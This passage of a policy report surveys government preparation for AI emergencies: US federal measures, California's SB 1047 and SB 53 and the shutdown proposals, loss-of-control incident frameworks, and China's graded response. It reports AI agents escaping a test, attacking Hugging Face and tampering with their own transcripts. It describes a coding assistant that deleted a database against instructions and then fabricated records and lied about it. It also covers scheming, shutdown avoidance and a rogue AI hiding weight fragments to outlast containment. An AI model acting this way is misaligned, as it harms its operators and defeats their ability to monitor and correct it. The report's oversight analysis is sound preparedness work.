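3. Place auditors or resident inspectors inside AI companies.
4. Create an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the President's security advisers.
5. Use briefings, hearings and training to make officials more aware of the threats.
6. Write plans for particular scenarios, with red lines, flowcharts and contact details.
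7. Hold regular emergency drills.
8. Protect model weights before dangerous systems exist.
9. Settle which agency does what.
10. Agree on red lines with other countries and set up fast emergency communication.

Regular government interviews, resident auditors and a dedicated emergency unit remain proposals. The government has made more progress on drills, though mainly for cyberattacks. In June 2024, shortly before the paper appeared, CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still called for regular exercises, contingency plans and stronger whistleblower protection.

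Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have held drills of their own to rehearse how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster.

Written plans are at an early stage. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to their existing incident response procedures. Ten months later, federal staff were still defining the problem. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes, and asked a workshop whether existing guidance was good enough. Their examples of malfunction include false answers and failures in critical infrastructure, but they do not include a system escaping control.

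Officials seem more aware of that danger than the ones in the first scenario. In a survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Action Plan called for high-security data centres, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. These centres are for defence and intelligence work, so they would not necessarily protect the model weights that commercial developers hold.

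The government has gone furthest in testing, but companies take part voluntarily. CAISI has agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Federation had warned that a new administration might cancel the reporting duty in the 2023 order, and wanted Congress to write such a duty into law. President Trump cancelled the duty, and the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on voluntary cooperation.

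Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify for early government access. Developers may then give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches, much like the Federation's worked example. Its job does not include handling reports that a model has become dangerous.

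These arrangements could easily miss the emergency in the first scenario, which arises from a company's in-house use of its system. A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies, but the access period is tied to a planned release.

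## California: from a vetoed shutdown rule to incident reports

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation, but California has tried to require emergency preparation by law. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to report certain incidents. After AI agents broke out of company tests in the summer of 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require a shutdown capability.

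### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have been the first US law to make companies that build large-scale models test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024). The text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, applied to two kinds of "covered model":

- a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices
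- a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed.

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run, as well as the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly fine-tuned versions and versions combined with other software. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off the machines of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

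The bill would have let each developer decide when to use the switch, but required it to describe those conditions in detail in a written safety protocol. No state official could have issued an emergency order. The Attorney General could have sued, asked a court for an injunction, and sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, by contrast, would have let federal officials order a halt themselves.

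The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It set no rule for weighing that disruption against the danger from the model. To make a sensible choice, the developer would have had to find out well before an emergency whether, for example, a hospital network or an electricity company relied on the model in its daily operations.

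### Copies on other people's computers

Opponents objected most strongly to the bill's effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In response to such complaints, Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty before the veto so that it covered only models that companies "directly control" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

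The change did not settle the dispute, because other duties in the bill still applied to derivatives. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a stranger downloaded the weights and spent $1 million removing the safeguards, the result still counted as a derivative. A company that publishes weights has to foresee such abuse beforehand, because it cannot monitor use and cut off dangerous customers the way a company that runs the model on its own computers can.

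Meta was then publishing the weights of its leading models, and Rob Sherman, one of its vice presidents, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". In the letter, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quoted, he also complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and would fragment regulation. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

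Wiener, by contrast, said that governments had too often waited for technology to do harm before acting. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A California Assembly committee called an earlier version of it a strong framework for oversight and cited loss of control among the dangers.

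Supporters and opponents could both point out that nobody can recall published weights. The period before release is therefore the last chance to take precautions, which is a good reason to impose a duty at that stage. But testers could not reliably predict what strangers would do with a model, so a cautious company might have responded to the duty by no longer publishing its largest models. Supporters could accept this for the few models that cost more than $100 million to train, but startups that built on those models could not.

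### Newsom's veto

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

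The first objection is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it applies to the law Newsom signed a year later, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The second objection applies better to ordinary products than to the emergencies Wiener had in mind. Using AI to approve loans is riskier than using the same model to write advertisements, and regulators can reasonably treat the two differently. But a model that can help build a weapon, or that escapes its developer's control, is dangerous before any customer has chosen a use for it. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test.

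Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their report recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and publish their own safety practices and the government would collect enough evidence to check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the new law into practice, explains that this approach is meant to help with a dilemma: writing rules too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long leaves the public exposed.

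### What developers must report under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and release transparency reports. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents.

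The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of several ways, such as through help with a weapon or a model evading control. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
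- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign government steals a developer's model weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to injury or death, by which time the government may have had the model for months.

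A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident presents an imminent threat, the developer must report it within 24 hours to law enforcement or another suitable authority, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They can file these summaries and their incident reports confidentially through a page run by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries could give the state early warning that a company's internal systems are becoming dangerous, but they contain the company's own conclusions, and the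 law doesn't require an outside evaluator to check them.

SB 53 requires developers to report dangers to the state but gives the state no power to stop a model. If a developer reported that it was losing control of a system and kept going anyway, the Office of Emergency Services could not use this law to order a halt. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report or breaking the developer's own published framework. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a harmful first violation would have been at least ten times as high.

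### The first rogue agents

The law's first public test came within seven months, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

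Snow's reading makes sense for the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. The agents tried to tamper with their own activity transcripts, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. Lawyers could argue about whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, considered whether the breach was reportable under the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found the answer "far from clear". A company could use that uncertainty to avoid reporting an incident.

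Wiener said after the hack that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI might have argued that the hack didn't qualify under that bill either. A shutdown switch probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because OpenAI would have had to know in time that its agents had escaped. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

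Outsiders can't easily find out whether companies have filed other reports under SB 53, or what officials did with them, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The Office may share them with the governor and legislators, sometimes with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. Starting in 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank, but in the law's first year it has also kept voters and researchers from judging whether the reporting system works.

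The state's other actions have been more visible. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI that month and later subpoenaed the company for more details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. An investigator can demand specific documents, which the Office of Emergency Services cannot do under SB 53. However, this investigation began only after the attack was public.

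In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have built on California's SB 53, each restoring a provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as SB 1047 would have done.

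The shorter deadline matters most when a danger is growing. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a careful report on an accident that is over, but it is a long wait if AI is rapidly speeding up the company's research. Audits help with a different weakness of SB 53, which is that it relies on what developers say about themselves. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its safety framework and has the staff and tools to notice an incident, but it is too infrequent to catch an emergency as it starts.

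Neither change creates a power to halt a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the definitions of an incident are similar, New York would not necessarily have received a report about Hugging Face under a faster deadline.

### The shutdown power returns

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by mid-November. He asked them how the state could require a kill switch, place outside evaluators in AI companies, and extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to public alarm over AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their tests and attacked other organisations.

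The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The governor's own announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out three main changes:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
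- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could "order an immediate shutdown in an emergency".
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The proposed trigger is thus "an emergency", and the authority is "the state". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds a condition: officials would use the power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. That would make the order a last resort and fill the gap in SB 53, under which a developer can report a danger and then ignore it. It would also delay the order, because officials would first have to establish that the company had refused, and the company might not yet know there was an escape to contain. OpenAI connected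 the Hugging Face attack to its own testing only after the victim had ended it.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which is based on summaries of the proposals, objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgement, which officials would have to exercise under pressure. It also warns that a shutdown order is little use if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out which other systems depend on the model. The recommendations partly address this second problem by requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down. SB 1047 would have required the capability and a written protocol, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

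Other recommendations would give officials better information before they had to decide. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and more kinds of incident would count. Companies would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protections that current staff have.

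The state would also license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

A state shutdown order could affect users well beyond California, because developers based there serve customers around the world. But it would not affect copies of a model on computers the developer doesn't control.

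The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation on the company's behalf. He had helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after the 2024 veto. Congress is also considering federal shutdown powers and could override any law California passes.

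## Incident plans for an AI system out of control

A shutdown order like the one California is considering works only while the developer still controls the model. RAND's July 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, by Somani and colleagues, covers what happens when that control fails. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

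Researchers have found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Each would weaken a different part of an emergency response. Testers can't rely on results from a model that deceives them. A model that resists shutdown may stop the developer from switching it off, and one that copies itself may keep running elsewhere after the developer switches off the original.

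Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on how safeguards would affect them. Companies' safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only one might call the government. These differences make it hard to set the emergency threshold that RAND found missing.

Officials don't share a definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A Senate bill of September 2025, as summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology, also includes systems that operate beyond their intended scope or behave contrary to human instruction. An emergency threshold based on the report's definition would hardly ever be met, but a faulty product might meet one based on the bill's.

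RAND has doubts about containment because of this uncertainty. It considers firewalls, malware detection and software that monitors individual computers essential, but says they may not be enough and that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and detection criteria, track compute, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting. They recommend that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. This division of work could leave a company to decide when an emergency involving its own AI system has begun.

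### Behaviours to watch for

The Institute for Security and Technology tried to supply the missing detection criteria in February 2026. It borrowed a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts choose "indicators", behaviours that would suggest a threat is developing. They then look for "indications", evidence that those behaviours are occurring. Choosing the indicators in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence.

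After four closed-door discussions, expert interviews and two crisis exercises, the Institute settled on seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating vulnerable users or human operators
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission, such as access to restricted networks
- pursuing a goal that looked right in training but turns out to be wrong in new situations
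- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

Unusual network connections and permission requests can reveal a system that is acquiring resources. Scheming is harder to detect. It may leave gaps or inconsistencies in a model's written reasoning, but a model that is good at scheming would try to avoid leaving them.

All seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments or products, so a first sighting can't serve as an emergency trigger. The Institute's warning scale therefore depends largely on where and how often the behaviours occur. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several products.

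One of the Institute's cases shows how hard the scale would be to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely told the operator that the data could not be restored. The Institute calls the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But the assistant also concealed what it had done, caused measurable harm and showed signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming, all of which fit Level 4. Officials would need a rule for such mixed cases before they could attach a government response to each level.

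### Reporting a weakened safety argument

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, setting out claims about its safety and the evidence for each. It defines an incident as any event that weakens one of those claims, rather than by a list of behaviours. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

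For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If a tester later showed that it could, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if there had been no attack. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires reports after someone has been harmed.

The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model. It could also require every relevant developer to correct the weakness, including those that had reported no incident. Ortega modelled this on aviation, where the lessons of one crash can become rules for every airline.

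The developer writes the claims, however, so a vague safety case would produce fewer reportable incidents. The definition also sets no minimum for how much an event must weaken a claim, so the agency could receive too many minor reports. The regime covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar safety cases for internal models. It would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from an internal test.

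### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework focuses on responding to a loss of control rather than detecting it. It builds on *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which classifies loss of control by degree. The framework adds a distinction between adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which control is lost without any intent to undermine it.

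In an adversarial incident, the AI system adapts to whatever officials do. Officials should therefore escalate deliberately, with more senior people authorising each harsher step, and keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. This approach follows the escalation ladder of Cold War nuclear strategy.

An accidental incident might begin when many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, as in a stock market flash crash. For such incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. An AI circuit breaker should disconnect the systems if it fails.

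The three classes of severity apply to both kinds of response:

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve an action |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on compute |
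| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them |

The classes of measures differ mainly in how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut it down widely. The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many.

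For adversarial incidents, the right measure depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A very capable system that has just escaped may still rely on a few computers that officials can identify. This brief period is the best time to act, and a costly Class 1 measure might then prevent the need for Class 2. Less capable agents that have copied themselves onto many consumer devices could be harder to remove.

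The framework is less convincing on slow accidents. Gruetzemacher counts society's gradual dependence on AI as accidental loss of control, but a process that takes years may have no sudden event to trip a circuit breaker. The paper also doesn't explain how officials would tell an accident from an attack. Confusing the two could be serious, because resetting the systems quickly is sensible after an accident but might restart a hostile AI.

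An AI system could survive containment if it had hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that reassembles them once it detects that the emergency is over. One proposed remedy is a "hunter/killer" AI that searches for the rogue system, but it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected network and computing equipment would be much more likely to work, but extremely expensive.

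### Justifying the most severe class

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power over the future and require extremely strong verification first. The paper proposes a general rule that the damage needed to justify a class of response should roughly equal the damage the response would cause.

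This rule leads to very different decisions depending on whether officials count past harm or expected harm. Counting only past harm would mean waiting for a catastrophe before acting, but a small probability of one could be enough to act if expected harm counts. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people but would certainly stop a system that might otherwise kill a billion. The shutdown would save lives on average if the chance that the threat was real exceeded 1%, or 2% if the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working.

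But officials who acted whenever the chance reached 1% would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and each mistake would kill 10 million people, which is a strong argument for demanding much better evidence. Before cutting power, they would need good reason to believe that the system was hostile and still spreading, that milder measures had failed, and that the system depended on that power. Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may not come quickly. A Class 1 network shutdown could make it even harder to reach by cutting the connections investigators use to gather evidence.

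The paper calls for authorisation at the highest political level but doesn't name an office. In the United States that would presumably mean the President. In RAND's crisis exercises, the most senior members of the National Security Council similarly meet to recommend a response. Gruetzemacher also suggests that infrastructure operators may need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. Such instructions would work in a communications blackout, but an ordinary cyberattack that caused a blackout could also trigger them.

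It is unclear which law the President would use. CNAS (2025) reviewed several existing emergency powers, and none of those it describes in detail is an obvious basis for shutting down the electricity grid:

- The National Emergencies Act gives access to more than 130 other legal powers but creates none itself.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, so it fits a foreign theft of weights better than an escape from an American laboratory.
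- The main provisions of the Defense Production Act had expired when CNAS was writing in November 2025.
- CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can issue emergency directives that take effect within hours, but they bind only civilian federal agencies and companies running systems for them.

A President also couldn't shut down infrastructure in other countries without getting their cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it. The paper's most practical advice is to make shutdowns less deadly by preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown if necessary. These preparations would also help after a natural disaster or a cyberattack, so governments can justify them without settling how likely loss of control is.

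### Finding experts in time

Any of these responses would need specialists who can work out what an AI system is doing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* found that the US government has some capable teams, but they are often small and overextended. Most of the relevant experts work elsewhere, and federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter.

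The study describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. They include AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the use of a model to design biological agents, and a failure in a military AI system that causes unintended escalation. Each would require a different mix of skills, so a single emergency team would struggle to cover them all.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, made up of experts who already hold security clearances, that the government could call up in a crisis. It also suggests faster clearances, wider powers to borrow staff from companies, and "zero-hour" contracts that agencies would arrange in advance and activate when needed.

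Conflicts of interest would be harder to resolve than paperwork, because in an emergency at one developer, many of the people who best understood the system would work for that developer or a competitor. The government would therefore still need its own experts, and it pays them much less than AI companies do. According to CNAS, the best-paid AI evaluation job in the 2025 budget request of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, paid $164,000, while similar jobs at OpenAI paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. CAISI's budget that year was between $10 million and $20 million. CNAS wanted to raise it to $59.2 million, enough for 100 staff.

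### What the AI Action Plan left out

The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, directs NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks, as Raunak and Cihon's slides show. It also directs agencies to update CISA's playbooks, which give federal agencies step-by-step instructions for handling cyber incidents. A new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would help infrastructure operators exchange warnings about AI threats. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*, one researcher welcomed the center as part of a government "nervous system" for detecting such threats.

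CNAS also approved of these measures but thought they needed more detail. It wanted the playbooks to define an AI incident and to distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that endanger infrastructure. AI companies will probably be among the first to notice an incident, so CNAS wanted them to help update the playbooks and join the new centre.

Its main criticism was that the Action Plan improves the flow of information without giving officials a quick way to change policy when a model crosses a critical threshold. New federal rules often take two or three years, but the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between the order that commissioned the Action Plan and its publication. CNAS proposed a second set of playbooks that would list the government's legal powers in each scenario and whom to alert. These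 playbooks would need regular updates, unlike the national plan for cyber incidents, which went eight years without a substantive revision.

CNAS also proposed a permanent AI Security Review Board to investigate incidents and publish its findings. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board completed only three major investigations, partly because its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to provide information. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and subpoena power. It could establish whether an emergency response had been justified, but CNAS doesn't make it responsible for deciding when to end one.

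These proposals would make the government better prepared, but they contain no equivalent of Gruetzemacher's classes and no new power to halt a model.

CNAS wanted the United States to discuss incident response with China as well, since an incident in either country could quickly spread to the other. China had already added AI to its national emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's February 2025 plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

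## China's graded response and Britain's proposed powers

China has brought AI risks into the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Britain is still deciding what powers ministers should have in an AI emergency, and Parliament took up the question in 2026 while debating a cybersecurity bill.

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) examines what Chinese regulators have built so far and proposes an addition to it. The paper is a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*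 (November 2025).

### Four phases and four levels

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, containment and rescue, and rebuilding. Since the early 2000s, officials have worked within a common framework that defines who is responsible for what and lets them mobilise resources quickly. In an AI emergency, they would start from a familiar procedure, unlike the American staffer imagined by Wasil and colleagues, who doesn't know whom to tell.

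In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies the four phases to companies offering generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four severity levels. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with a model, and backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an attacker change how a model behaves.

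Zhang and colleagues don't explain what separates the four levels, but they define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. That threshold is in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

The levels measure how serious an incident is, whereas Gruetzemacher's three classes measure how disruptive a response may be. Officials need a rule connecting the two to tell which incidents justify a shutdown.

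The guide gives much of the work to the companies. For each phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest further measures, some of which would also involve government agencies and the firms that supply compute:

| Phase | What the guide asks of AI companies | Examples of what the researchers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | Safety measures tied to capability thresholds; a dedicated channel to the authorities |
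| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; a watch on computing clusters for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly once they identify an emergency | Suspending or restricting public and internal access to a dangerous model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Investigations that don't assign blame; drills based on past incidents and near misses |

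The suggestion to restrict internal access is important because a company could otherwise withdraw a dangerous model from the public and keep using it for its own research.

### Which Chinese rules are binding

The guide is a recommendation. The main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023. Companies must register any public-facing model that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the model must pass a security assessment before release. To pass, a company has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable.

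A recommended standard from April 2025 explains how to meet these requirements. It covers 31 risks, from forbidden content and discrimination to unreliable service, and calls for companies to have a way to respond quickly to emergencies. In October 2025 China also added language to its Cybersecurity Law on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guide covers cyberattacks, possibly including very damaging ones, but neither it nor the April standard requires companies to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape their control. In a February 2024 draft of the April standard, TC260 did tell companies to pay attention to self-replicating AI, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The committee's broader AI Safety Governance Framework also warns of weapons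 of mass destruction and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

Chinese officials had a small practical test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any risk they found.

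The authorities acted before any catastrophe and aimed the restrictions at users they could easily direct. This approach would be less effective against software running on private computers or outside China.

### Adding safety policies to China's system

Zhang and colleagues propose adding a requirement for frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to specific safety measures if their models reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, has included thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, and reaching one leads to tighter security.

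In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that gives China a home-grown template for such policies. It sets two kinds of threshold. As a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line", such as by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on the model's further development or release.

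The proposal would add two requirements to the registration process. Companies already submit documents about their training data and their plans for monitoring a model in use. They would also submit a safety policy that sets several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the measures they would take at each one. Models already have to pass tests for the 31 listed risks, and the proposal would add tests for catastrophic risks, possibly those the Shanghai laboratory has developed. Regulators could refuse to register a model whose developer failed either requirement.

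This would give China a trigger based on what a model can do, enforced by officials who can already keep the model off the market. But companies register a model only when they want to release it, so a company automating its own research could use its best model internally for months beforehand. Regulators would have to apply the safety policy during development to catch a sudden gain in capability.

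Companies' record on voluntary promises supports making the policies compulsory. Twenty companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues name. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Western commitments have weakened too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem.

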